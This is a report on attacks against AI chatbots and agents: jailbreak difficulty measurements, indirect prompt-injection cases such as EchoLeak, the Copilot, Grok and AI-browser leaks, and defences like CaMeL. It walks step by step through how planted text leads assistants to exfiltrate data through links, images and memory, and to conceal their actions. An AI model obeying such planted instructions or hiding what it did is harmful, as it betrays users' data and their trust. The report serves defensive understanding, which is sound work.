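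The Instagram case of 2026 was much more serious. Meta, which owns Instagram, had built an AI-assisted support tool that people locked out of their accounts could ask to email them a password reset link. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, explains that the system did not check whether the email address given matched the one on file. An attacker could therefore name someone else's account, give their own email address, receive the link, choose a new password and log in, unless the account's owner had turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone.

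The intruders could have read direct messages and seen phone numbers and dates of birth, although Meta does not know what they looked at. The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) record that the breach affected 20,225 people, began on 17 April and was discovered on 31 May. The true total may be smaller, because Meta's count could include some owners who had reset their own passwords through the tool. According to SecurityWeek, the accounts included those of the Obama White House and the cosmetics chain Sephora.

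Whittaker (2026), in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, describes hackers tricking the chatbot simply by asking it. Meta says the tool "worked properly" and that the bug was in a separate piece of code. Both accounts can be true, and together they make this a worse version of the shop's second design. No working check stood between the request and the reset link, so nobody had to talk the model out of a rule. Training the model to refuse more often would have been the wrong fix. Meta disabled the tool and promised to repair the address check before bringing it back, which matches the shop's first design.

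Heaton (2026) describes related weaknesses in customer-service chatbots in *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*. Inti De Ceukelaire, of the security company Intigriti, spent a few weekends testing these bots and earned over $50,000 in bug bounties, which companies pay for reports of flaws. Some of the bots could email a customer a transcript of the chat. De Ceukelaire forged the sender's address on an email so that a request appeared to come from a genuine customer. He then typed a simple instruction that made the bot send what amounted to a phishing message from the company's own address. This put the recipient at risk, even though they might never have used the chatbot.

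Some abuse costs only the operator. In *Váš firemní chatbot může pracovat pro hackery* ("Your company chatbot may be working for hackers"), Brejlová reports from a specialist's talk in Prague that people can use a simple customer-service bot in place of a paid AI service. A shop may therefore end up paying for a stranger to get help with homework.

Few public cases from 2025 and 2026 show someone manipulating a customer-service bot into giving up personal data, and Instagram's is by far the clearest. The small number of public cases is weak evidence that such manipulation is rare, because it can go unnoticed. Meta took six weeks to notice that thousands of accounts had been hijacked, including some famous ones, and a small shop might never notice that its bot was giving away one address at a time.

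### How hard current models are to jailbreak

Staff at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, pose as attackers and look for *universal jailbreaks*, methods that work across a range of forbidden requests. By December 2025 they had found one for every system they had tested, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, but the effort required had risen sharply. For one system, an expert took 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness that got answers to 98% of requests about biological misuse. For another, released six months later, it took over seven hours and a new attack, which worked on 89%.

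Protection was also uneven. Davies (2025), one of the institute's researchers, reported in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that getting past the safeguards took about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. He found that scores on capability tests explained less than 10% of the variation in resistance between models (R² = 0.097), so more capable models aren't necessarily harder to jailbreak. The difference comes from how much engineering a company puts into its defences. Those defences are especially weak when a company publishes a model's weights, because anyone running the model can cheaply train the refusals away and leave out the classifiers.

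In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The institute also found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that made the model produce forbidden cybersecurity material in response to every malicious query OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

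*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would spend to find a jailbreak method that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. The researchers broke known jailbreaks into components, recombined them automatically and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four models. For an attacker with the same tools, they estimated a cost of $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 across all the fields tested, $24 for cyberattacks alone, and under $300 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found no such method for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and put the cost of finding one above $14,000. Because they mostly recombined existing tricks and held some attacks back, an expert who invents new techniques might still succeed against those two models.

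Results from providers' own tests need similarly careful reading. According to SC Media, participants in Anthropic's public bug bounty for Fable 5 made about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours and found two jailbreaks that worked only on particular simple tasks, but no universal one. The attempts averaged 36 seconds each, so most were probably quick or automated, unlike the institute's seven hours of expert work on a single system.

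OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the failure rate fell from 41% to 8.5%. OpenAI chose the test set, so this is not an independent measurement. It also runs classifiers on top of the model's refusals, so the failure rate is not the share of attacks that would succeed in practice.

New versions can do worse on some measures. In its system card, or safety report, for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says it found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, the version with extra safeguards. But Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models had. The model handled such requests better with the safety instructions in the system prompt of Anthropic's own app. Businesses that build on the model write their own system prompts and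 may not include similar instructions.

Nearly all of these figures concern help with weapons or cyberattacks, where providers concentrate their defences. None measures how often a model would keep to a shop's rule about postcodes. A classifier trained to spot questions about pathogens isn't designed to block Ann's address, so Ben would probably need closer to 10 minutes than seven hours.

### Attack or curiosity

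Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, with safeguards meant to prevent its use in cyberattacks. A well-known jailbreaker who uses the name Pliny the Liberator soon claimed to have got round them. *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026), a post on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, treats this as a plain failure of a security restriction. The US government restricted the model on 12 June. It lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after Anthropic had dealt with the cybersecurity jailbreak that prompted them, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*.

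Anthropic denied that Pliny's method was a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reports the company's argument that pushing a model past a conversational refusal is different from defeating the classifiers behind it, and that it had seen no evidence of genuinely dangerous output. Anthropic also said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak.

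Anthropic has since proposed a scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, from CJS-0 to CJS-4, based partly on how much capability an attacker gains and how broadly. SecurityBrief UK reports Anthropic's complaint that no common standard exists. A company that sells a model benefits from a scale that rates most jailbreaks as minor. A scale is still needed, though, because "jailbreak" currently covers both getting a chatbot to write a rude poem about a parcel company and getting working help with an attack on a hospital.

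Jailbreaking can be seen as mostly curiosity, given who does it. Many of the British users who had tried it did so for fun or out of curiosity. Bakke and Beauchamp published their results as jokes, and De Ceukelaire reported his to the companies. Treating all of them as criminals would discourage the people who find flaws first.

But a technique works just as well for the next person who uses it. Criminals shared videos showing how to take over Instagram accounts through Meta's tool, and FAR.AI found that about fifteen minutes of searching turned up the components of some successful jailbreaks. A shop can't tell from a message whether Ben is bored or looking for Ann, but it doesn't need to know if its software checks the login before releasing her order.

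## How planted text turns an assistant against its user

Ben had to type his stories into the shop's chatbot himself to get Ann's address. An attacker who uses prompt injection doesn't have to talk to the chatbot, because the planted text enters the chatbot's context when someone else makes an ordinary request.

### The clinic email again

Suppose the patient who connected Gmail to ChatGPT receives what looks like an appointment reminder from the clinic. A stranger sent it. Below the reminder, the stranger has added a passage that the patient's screen doesn't show, with instructions for an AI model to find the patient's latest test result and pass it on. The patient never opens the email, but asks ChatGPT to summarise the clinic's latest message. If the attack works, it goes like this:

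1. The software searches the mailbox, finds the forged reminder and adds its text to the context, including the hidden passage.
2. The model follows the hidden passage as if the patient had written it.
3. The model outputs a request to search the mailbox for test results. The software runs the search, because the patient has granted access to the mailbox, and adds the real result to the context.
4. The model puts the result into something that leaves the chat.
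5. The patient reads a normal summary of an appointment reminder.

The test result can reach the stranger in several ways. If ChatGPT has permission to send email, it can email the result to the stranger. It can also write a link to the stranger's website that includes the result in the web address. If the patient clicks the link, the website receives the result.

An image can do the same without a click. To show an image from the web, an app requests it from the computer that hosts it, and the address in that request can contain extra text. If the model writes an image address that includes the test result, and the app loads the image automatically, the stranger's computer receives the result before the patient has read any of the reply.

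The stranger never needs the patient's password, because ChatGPT does the searching with the patient's permission. Security specialists use the term "confused deputy" for a program that uses its authority on behalf of someone who has none. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, warns that an attack may also work without any direct input from the user, for instance when an assistant processes new mail automatically.

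Most of these attempts fail because models often ignore planted instructions and providers add other protections. But when one succeeds, the patient has little reason to suspect anything.

### The three conditions for theft

Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* explains that an assistant is exposed to this theft when it has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". All three have to be present in the same task, so removing any one prevents the theft.

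| What the patient's assistant lacks | What happens to the attack | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content: it reads only text the patient typed | The stranger's passage never enters the context | The assistant can still make its own mistakes |
| Private data: it sees the forged reminder but no other mail, memories or past messages | The model may obey, but it has nothing worth sending | The summary can be false |
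| A way out: it can't send messages, load outside images or produce working links | The test result reaches the context and stays in the chat | The summary can be false, and an assistant with permission to delete mail could delete it |

Content is "untrusted" if someone other than the user could have written it. That covers nearly all email, including email from people the user knows, since a criminal may have taken over a friend's account. An assistant that read no untrusted content would be safe from planted text, but it couldn't summarise an inbox.

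It is also hard to keep private data away from an assistant. Even without access to a mailbox, an assistant has the current conversation in its context, and often memories from earlier ones. If a patient describes symptoms to a chatbot and then asks it to read a web page, an attacker who planted text on that page could try to steal the description.

The way out for data is usually the easiest of the three to restrict. This year, the security company Adversa AI used a web page to make xAI's chatbot Grok leak a user's data. The same theft didn't work on Google's Gemini because its tool for running code has no access to outside websites, according to The Register's *Grok chat duped into swallowing injected instructions*. Adversa could still use the technique to make Gemini produce dangerous instructions that its filters would normally block.

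The three conditions apply only to data theft. Someone who wants to mislead a user only needs the assistant to read untrusted content, because a false summary does harm once the user believes it.

### From a name to EchoLeak

Willison named prompt injection in September 2022. The typical example then was a user who overrode a developer's instruction by typing a new one into a simple app. In *Not what you've signed up for* (February 2023), Greshake and colleagues described the version that threatens users, which they called indirect prompt injection. They showed that an attacker could put the instructions in material that a model would retrieve later. In one demonstration, text on a web page led Microsoft's Bing chatbot to try to find out the user's name and pass it on through a link.

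Researchers soon found similar leaks in other products. The security researcher behind Embrace The Red reported one to Microsoft in 2023, and Microsoft was the first company to fix this kind of flaw. Fixes for Claude, Google's Bard (now Gemini), GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT followed. Embrace The Red describes the flaw as one of the most common in AI applications.

In June 2025, researchers at Aim Security made public EchoLeak, an attack of this kind on Microsoft 365 Copilot, a widely used office product. Copilot can read an employee's email and files in OneDrive, SharePoint and Teams. An attacker only had to send the employee an email containing planted text. When Copilot later drew on the mailbox to answer an ordinary question, that text could make it send out company data, even if the employee had never opened the email or clicked on anything.

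Hive Security reports that the EchoLeak flaw has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and describes it as the first "zero-click" prompt injection demonstrated in a working AI product. It also presents EchoLeak as a theft in which files vanish within forty seconds, which dramatises what the researchers showed to be possible. Microsoft fixed the flaw before the researchers published and said that it had affected no customers.

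### What researchers demonstrated in 2026

The year's best-known cases followed the same pattern: security researchers wrote the malicious text, tested it on accounts they controlled and told the company.

In January, Microsoft fixed a flaw in Copilot that let an attacker steal a user's data if the user clicked a link. Researchers from the security firm Varonis built a link that opened Copilot and immediately ran their instructions. They obtained the user's name, location and details of events from the Copilot chat history, according to Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot*. The theft continued after the user closed the chat, and the security software that companies install on employees' computers didn't detect it.

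The next targets were AI browsers, which can click, type and use the websites their user is signed in to, so they meet all three conditions by design. On 30 June, The Hacker News' *New BioShocking Attack Tricks AI Browsers Into Leaking User Credentials* (2026) reported that the security firm LayerX had made six AI browsers and assistants copy a user's login details and send them to an attacker. LayerX planted the text on a web page that led the models to treat what they were doing as part of a game. eSecurity Planet's *BioShocking AI* lists the products as ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity Comet, Genspark, Sigma, Fellou and the Claude extension for Chrome, and calls the attack a proof of concept.

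OpenAI fixed Atlas, Anthropic's patch reportedly failed, Perplexity declined to act and the three smaller companies didn't reply, according to PointGuard AI's *BioShocking Tricks AI Browsers Into Handing Over User Passwords*. PointGuard AI sells AI security products, so it has some interest in giving a bleak account. But six months earlier, OpenAI itself had described some attacks on AI browsers as likely here to stay, Nolan (2025) reported in *Fortune*.

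In August, researchers made Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal a password from a user's inbox. This appears to be the flaw that OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026) credits Varonis with finding, in which a specially made link could extract sensitive data. The United Nations University reports that Varonis told Microsoft about the flaw in December 2025 and that Microsoft released a patch on 18 August 2026.

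UNU considers another part of the same research more worrying. A web page could add an attacker's instructions to Copilot's memory when a user asked Copilot to summarize the page. The instructions influenced later conversations and remained even if the user changed passwords or switched devices. The user would have had to check Copilot's memory settings to find and remove them.

The Grok attack became public in the same week. Adversa placed disguised instructions on a web page, and when a user asked Grok to read the page, the chatbot sent out the user's name, location and chat history. Gridinsoft's *Grok Cryptographic Context Injection Could Leak Chat History* points out that Adversa demonstrated a leak of only the current conversation, not every conversation in the account. That could still be serious for someone who had been discussing a diagnosis or a debt.

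Adversa says it reported the flaw to xAI on 3 June and followed up on 4 and 10 August. xAI acknowledged the report but gave no date for a fix. Grok was still leaking data when Ars Technica published *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) on 20 August, eleven weeks after the first warning.

OECD's *Grok AI Vulnerability Enables Encrypted Data Exfiltration Attack* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes the case as directly linked to harm. An AI system generated that description, and the case was a demonstration by researchers. Anyone who estimates how many people have lost data by counting entries in such databases will therefore include some thefts that never happened.

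These demonstrations show that the attack works on major products and that some companies take months to fix a reported flaw, but they can't show whether a criminal found the same flaws first.

### Planted text that people have used

Criminals have planted text for AI systems in real emails since at least 2025, though much of it targeted mail filters. One email, sent on 6 September 2025, posed as a Booking.com invoice and contained hidden instructions for AI scanners to rate it as harmless, according to SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners*. Hackread's *Scammers Use Hidden Text to Bypass AI Email Filters in Phishing Scams* describes a 2026 analysis by Sublime Security that found more scams of this kind. If the hidden text works, the filter lets through a message it should have stopped, but the scammer still has to fool the recipient.

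By October 2026, criminals were also targeting the assistants that summarise people's inboxes. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes phishing emails analysed by the security company Barracuda. The emails targeted the recipient with an attachment that led to malware or a stolen password, and they also contained hidden instructions for the assistant to present the email as legitimate or urgent. Someone who had sensibly ignored the email might then see it again at the top of a summary.

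Arntz (2026), in *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant*, describes another of Barracuda's examples, in which an attacker used hidden text to tell the assistant to add a false priority task to change a supplier's payment details. An employee who trusted the summary could have paid the attacker. The assistant doesn't need access to private files or a way to send anything out, because the employee makes the payment.

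Barracuda did not say how widespread the emails were, and Mascellino names no victims. There is no single flaw for a company to repair, because whether the hidden text reaches the model depends, as Arntz explains, on how each product prepares an email before the model reads it. Barracuda and StrongestLayer, which reported the Booking.com email, both sell email security and benefit from drawing attention to the threat, but they described emails that someone had actually sent.

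Legitimate companies plant text too. Microsoft (2026) found businesses hiding instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking the button sends the visitor's assistant an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. Microsoft counted more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. A patient who later asks for a good clinic could get an advertisement that looks like advice, even though no data leaves the chat.

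In December, a developer was using an AI agent to manage his account with Alibaba Cloud, the Chinese cloud computing company, through its official command-line tool, a program that accepts typed commands. After about an hour of normal use, Alibaba's servers began to answer some requests with a long block of English text written for the agent. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), the text contained a request for the developer's login name and email address, his computer's public internet address, the location of his project's code, and the agent's task, instructions and tools.

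The developer sent nothing. He checked that the responses had come from Alibaba's own servers, and the company confirmed this on 2 December. Alibaba described the text as a security measure against suspected automated abuse and promised to stop sending such measures as prompts. The company said heavy use had triggered it, but a single request was enough in the developer's tests. Cornelißen (2026), in *Alibaba-CLI schickte Agenten Prompt Injection*, notes that nobody knows whether other people's agents complied, and that Alibaba has not confirmed making the change.

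Alibaba may well have wanted only to identify abusive bots, but it tried to get an agent to collect information from a customer's computer without asking the customer. Alibaba Cloud itself sells protection against prompt injection. The case also shows a weakness in restricting where an agent can send data. The agent was supposed to send the data to an address on Alibaba's own domain, so a customer who had allowed it to contact only Alibaba would not have blocked the transfer.

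About forty minutes earlier, James Kettle, a researcher at the security company PortSwigger, had published almost the same text, which a website he was testing had served to his AI tool. Cornelißen found no confirmed connection between the two cases. If there is none, more than one organisation is using the same text to question visiting agents.

### How much planted text is out there

Several teams have tried to count planted instructions. Google searched monthly snapshots of the public web, each containing two to three billion pages, and published the results in April 2026. Most of what it found was pranks, attempts to improve a business's ranking in AI answers, attempts to keep AI agents away, or harmless guidance on how to summarise a page. A few prompts were meant to steal data, and they were crude. Others were meant to make an assistant delete all the files on its user's computer, which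 Google thought unlikely to succeed.

Google also found 32% more malicious prompts in February 2026 than in November 2025. It gave no totals, so the rise could be from 100 to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. AI News (2026) reported that web pages were "actively hijacking" companies' AI agents, but Google had counted only attempts.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) reports 12,075 confirmed planted prompts in an October 2025 snapshot of 1.2 billion web addresses. They were on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Website owners had planted 81% of them. Only 220, or 1.8%, were in comments and similar user posts, where an outsider could most easily plant text on someone else's site. Adding results from two other search services brought the total to about 15,400 prompts, of which roughly 4,000 were meant to protect a site's content from AI and 3,000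 to identify AI visitors.

GitHub, the website where programmers share and discuss code, gives a better view of deliberate attacks. Anyone with an account can report a bug there, and many projects now have AI agents that read the reports and hold keys to the project's code. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched 142.7 million bug reports, proposed changes and comments, mostly from the past year, for text that GitHub hides from human readers. They found 2,281 pieces of hidden text addressed to AI. Two thirds were notes that projects had left for their own agents, and only 43 were attacks, about one for every 3.3 million items searched.

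Some of those 43 attackers had prepared carefully. More than half of the attacks targeted the agents that projects use to sort reports or check code. One in five attacks named an agent's real tools or output fields, so the attacker must have studied how the project worked. In July 2026, an ordinary-looking bug report to Google's Gemini CLI project contained hidden text meant to make the project's agent expose an access key. Nakibly and Babo later tried the attacks on five models in a closed test, and one small model followed the planted instructions in 19% of them.

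These studies measure how much text people have planted but not how much data anyone has stolen with it, because only the user's assistant, and perhaps its provider's logs, would show whether a planted instruction worked.

### What the shortage of confirmed thefts means

Most attacks found in use have tried to improve rankings, weaken spam filters or trigger a careless payment. Researchers have repeatedly shown that attackers can use planted text to steal private data, but the public cases described here include no confirmed large-scale thefts, and there are competing explanations for why.

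The planted prompts found on the web so far seem to pose little danger, but they are a poor guide to what a skilled attacker could do. Google's sweep mostly found individual website owners running experiments or playing pranks. Models also ignore most of the simple prompts on the web. In tests by Khodayari and colleagues, even the most susceptible model obeyed in no more than 8% of trials. LayerX, however, needed only one web page to get login details from six products. A low average success rate also doesn't help the person affected because, as Willison argues, a single successful theft is enough to lose private data.

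Thefts may also be happening without anyone noticing. The user sees a normal summary, and the data leaves through a product that the user or employer has approved, which is how Varonis's January attack got past security software. Public counts would miss most of these thefts, because an attacker who wants one patient's test results would email that patient rather than post instructions on a public website. Google also began by searching for known phrases, as did Khodayari and colleagues. When Nakibly and Babo tried a similar search on a month of GitHub posts, 116 of the 123 candidates were false alarms, mainly coincidental wording and people discussing prompt injection. The search would also have missed any attack worded in a new way.

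It can be hard to tell whether hidden text in an email is meant for AI. An analyst who examined a 2025 phishing campaign against Gmail users thought its hidden text was, but could not be certain, according to TechNadu's *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection*. Kochavi and Wolstencroft (2026), in *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion*, found criminals using a technique popularized by prompt injection just to hide words from ordinary email filters. Counts of attacks on AI based on hidden text can therefore be too high as well as too low.

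Google favours a third explanation, that attackers haven't yet needed the method. Prompt injection used to be difficult, and an assistant that obeyed often couldn't carry out the attacker's instructions reliably. A rough calculation shows how unattractive it would have been in 2024. If an attacker sends N emails, a share a of the recipients have an assistant that reads their mail, and a share s of those assistants obey and get the data out, then

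expected thefts = N × a × s.

In Grosse and Ebert's British figures from mid-2024, about 1.7% of adults used a chatbot weekly and had connected one to their email. If the attack worked on 1% of those adults, a million emails would have produced about 170 thefts, but an ordinary phishing email can work on any of the million people who receive it. The 1% success rate is a guess, and the 1.7% leaves out assistants built into email programs. Still, the small number of possible victims alone would have given criminals a reason to keep using ordinary phishing.

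This explanation fits the evidence better than the claim that the danger is low, because the demonstrations have shown that the attack can work. It is harder to distinguish from poor detection, because unnoticed attacks wouldn't appear in the public record either. The two explanations should become easier to tell apart as more people connect assistants to their accounts. If criminals have been waiting for more people to target, attempts to steal data should become more common and more skilful, as Google expects. Evidence of any thefts already going unnoticed would most likely be in providers' own logs, which outside researchers can't search.

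## Defences against planted text and their measured limits

Stealing the patient's test result takes several steps, and a defence can interrupt any of them. The provider can train the model to ignore the stranger's hidden passage, or filter the passage out before the model reads it. It can also prevent the passage from influencing decisions about what to do next, block the routes by which the result could leave, or have the assistant ask the patient before it acts. Google combines several of these defences in Gemini, so that attackers have to use methods that take more resources or are easier to spot.

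### Training the model to rank its instructions

A provider can train a model on conversations in which two sources give conflicting instructions and reward it for obeying the one with more authority. OpenAI's chain of command depends on this kind of training. An email or web page has no authority of its own, so the model should treat a command inside it as content rather than carry it out.

Google DeepMind (2025) used software to generate planted instructions aimed at sensitive information, then trained Gemini on these examples to carry on with the user's original request. Attacks then succeeded less often, though many still worked, and Gemini did about as well as before on ordinary tasks. In one email test, an automated attacker that kept revising its text succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% against Gemini 2.5, according to SecurityWeek. The two versions also differed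 in other ways, so the training may not account for the whole drop.

Such training causes few problems until the user wants the model to follow instructions in a document. For example, a patient may ask an assistant to fill in a clinic's form as the accompanying email explains. The model then has to follow only the parts of the email that serve the request, and training makes this more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Providers can also mark outside text as data, for instance by putting tags around it, which David C lists among the techniques that make an attack harder. But Ye and colleagues found that the way a passage sounds can influence a model more than its label does.

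### Filtering the text first

Some filters are classifiers that block a suspicious email before the model reads it. Others rewrite the email, or mask or remove anything that could steer the model, an approach that *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls prompt sanitization. David C warns against filters that look for known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. A trained classifier handles new wording better but still makes mistakes.

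Filters can also remove text that the user needs. The clinic's email may tell the patient to reply by Friday and not to eat before a blood test, and a filter that deleted every instruction would remove both.

False alarms are another problem for filters because attacks are so rare. Nakibly and Babo found about one attack for every 3.3 million GitHub items they searched. If a filter wrongly flagged one harmless item in a thousand, it would raise about 3,300 false alarms for each real attack in that collection. A provider can reduce false alarms by making the filter more lenient, but then more attacks get through.

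### Planning before reading

In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published CaMeL, a design that assumes planted text will sometimes fool a model and limits what happens next. It uses two models and an ordinary program, called an interpreter, that runs between them. Suppose the patient asks, "Find the clinic's latest email and send my sister the date of my appointment."

1. A planning model receives the patient's request and nothing else. It writes a short program: find the latest email from the clinic, extract the date, look up the sister's address in the contacts, and send her the date.
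2. The interpreter runs this program line by line. It fetches the email but never shows it to the planning model.
3. A second model, which the designers call quarantined, reads the email and returns a date. It has no tools, so it can't search the mailbox even if it obeys the hidden passage.
4. The interpreter labels each value with where it came from and who may receive it. The date came from an email, and the sister's address came from the patient's contacts.
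5. Before it sends anything, the interpreter checks the labels against written rules. A rule might allow messages to people in the contacts, but block an address that came from an email or ask the patient about it.

The hidden passage can't add a step, because the planning model finished the program before any model read the email. This protection works even if neither model detects the attack.

The designers tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with planted text. They reported that it completed 77% of the tasks with its protections in place, compared with 84% for an undefended system. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* also describes the loss of usefulness as fairly modest, and reports that CaMeL was much more secure on AgentDojo than three simpler defences: marking outside text as data, repeating the user's request after that text, and removing tools that the task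 doesn't need.

The lost tasks tend to be ones nobody can plan in advance. If the patient asks the assistant to "do whatever the clinic needs", the planning model can't write the program without knowing what the email contains. Developers also have to write rules for every tool, and an overly strict rule will block ordinary requests.

David C describes a simpler rule from an online discussion, in which a model's permissions drop to those of the person whose text it is processing. A stranger has no right to search the patient's mailbox, so an assistant that has just read the stranger's email would lose that right too. The rule is easy to understand and would have stopped the theft, but it would also stop the assistant from putting the appointment in the patient's calendar after reading the clinic's email.

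### Blocking the way out

Gemini's software removes suspicious web addresses from replies and cleans up formatting code that could make an app load an outside image. This blocks the attack route that doesn't require the user to click anything, and most users lose only an occasional picture or link.

A tool that has to send data to be useful is harder to restrict. A company can run an assistant in a *sandbox*, a closed environment with only a few permitted connections. But if the sandbox allows email, planted text can still make the assistant send private data in a plausible message, as *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out. A list of approved websites has the same weakness, as the Alibaba case showed.

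CaMeL's labels allow finer control, because the interpreter can allow an email to the patient's sister but keep a test result out of it. But someone must first decide who may receive which information, and patients may not know this until a case comes up.

### Asking the user first

Gemini also asks users to confirm some actions, and ChatGPT may do the same with connected apps. Most patients would become suspicious if they read a request to confirm sending a test result to an unknown address.

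A patient may not read each approval request carefully, because nearly every request is harmless. If an assistant asks for approval 20 times a day, the patient makes about 7,300 decisions a year, and perhaps none of them involves an attack. The patient learns to press "Allow" without reading, a habit known as *approval fatigue*. People have made the same mistake with login prompts. Uber reported in 2022 that an intruder had repeatedly triggered login requests on a contractor's phone until the contractor accepted one.

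Asking users to approve fewer actions reduces approval fatigue, but someone then has to decide which actions are too minor to need approval. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test scenario in which a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. Planted text makes the assistant mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Few people would expect an assistant to ask before marking an email as read, and most would agree if it did.

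An approval request also helps only if it is accurate. A model that has followed instructions in planted text may describe its action misleadingly, so the software should show the actual recipient and message rather than the model's explanation. Dziemian and colleagues note that many products already record what the agent did, but that these records are too long and complicated for people to check effectively.

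### What the tests found

Much of the public evidence comes from two competitions in which people tried to make AI agents misbehave. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one in which nearly 2,000 entrants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. On average, planted text succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for direct requests. For breaches of confidentiality, the rates were 29.8% and 7.8%.

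Dziemian and colleagues ran the second competition, which had a $40,000 prize pool. The 464 entrants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. They saw the whole conversation and knew which harmful action they had to cause. They could read the agent's response and revise their text before submitting it, but they didn't know which company's model they were attacking. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of it.

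Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models weren't reliably safer, because the correlation between capability and attack success was weak and could have been chance (r = −0.31, p = 0.3). Researchers had trained one of the models, Meta's SecAlign-70B, specifically to resist planted instructions. It was one of the models with published weights, which were generally easier to attack, but it may still have been harder to attack than the model it was built from.

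Companies publish figures for newer models. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of those in outside content, which means that 0.01% of direct attacks succeeded, compared with 2.87% of those using planted text. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes a similar gap for an earlier model, and one also appeared in the 2025 competition. A model's resistance to jailbreaks is therefore a poor guide to how it will handle a malicious email.

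Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, states that the model did at least as well as Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it reports. VentureBeat and Digital Applied (2026) give figures from Anthropic's earlier cards, which are in the table beside the competition results.

| Source | Model and setting | Attacker and number of attempts | Attacks that succeeded |
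|---|---|---|---|
| *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* | 22 models as agents | People; about 1.8 million attempts, including direct ones | 27.1% on average for planted text |
| Dziemian and colleagues | 13 models using tools, writing code or controlling a screen | People who could adapt; about 272,000 attempts | 0.5% to 8.5%, depending on the model |
| VentureBeat | Claude Opus 4.6, writing code | 200 attempts | 0% |
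| VentureBeat | Claude Opus 4.6, controlling a screen, no added safeguards | 1 attempt | 17.8% |
| VentureBeat | The same | Up to 200 attempts | 78.6% |
| VentureBeat | The same, with safeguards | Up to 200 attempts | 57.1% |
| Digital Applied | Claude Fable 5, writing code | An attacker that adapted; 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% |

### Why these figures can't form a ranking

Gemini 2.5 Pro's results from the 2026 competition show how much a measured attack success rate depends on the method. Under the competition's rules, the rate was 8.5%. It would have been about 16% if the judges had ignored whether the agent hid what it had done. The researchers later replayed 2,679 attacks that had each beaten at least one of the models, and 45% of them worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

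The success rate also depends on how researchers count attempts. Entrants made 8,648 successful attacks, which is 3.2% of all their attempts but 12.8% of the 67,634 they formally submitted for judging. A company could honestly publish either number. The 2025 competition recorded about 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts, or 3.4%, but its average success rate for all attacks is 12.7%, so the average must use a different method of counting.

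In the table, Fable 5 has a higher coding rate (0.41%) than the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 (0%), probably because it faced different scenarios or a stronger attacker rather than because it is less safe. The rate for Opus 4.6 ranged from 0% to 78.6% depending on the task and the number of attempts, so a patient whose assistant operates a web browser would learn little from the model's coding score.

A low attack success rate can also mean that the attacks were out of date. PromptArmor, which sells AI security products, says its *FrontierBreach* test is the only one it knows of that has recorded successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. If so, the model would have had a perfect score on every other test the company knows of. Dziemian and colleagues note that attackers who adapted their methods have also beaten published defences, including some whose designers had reported a 0% attack success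 rate.

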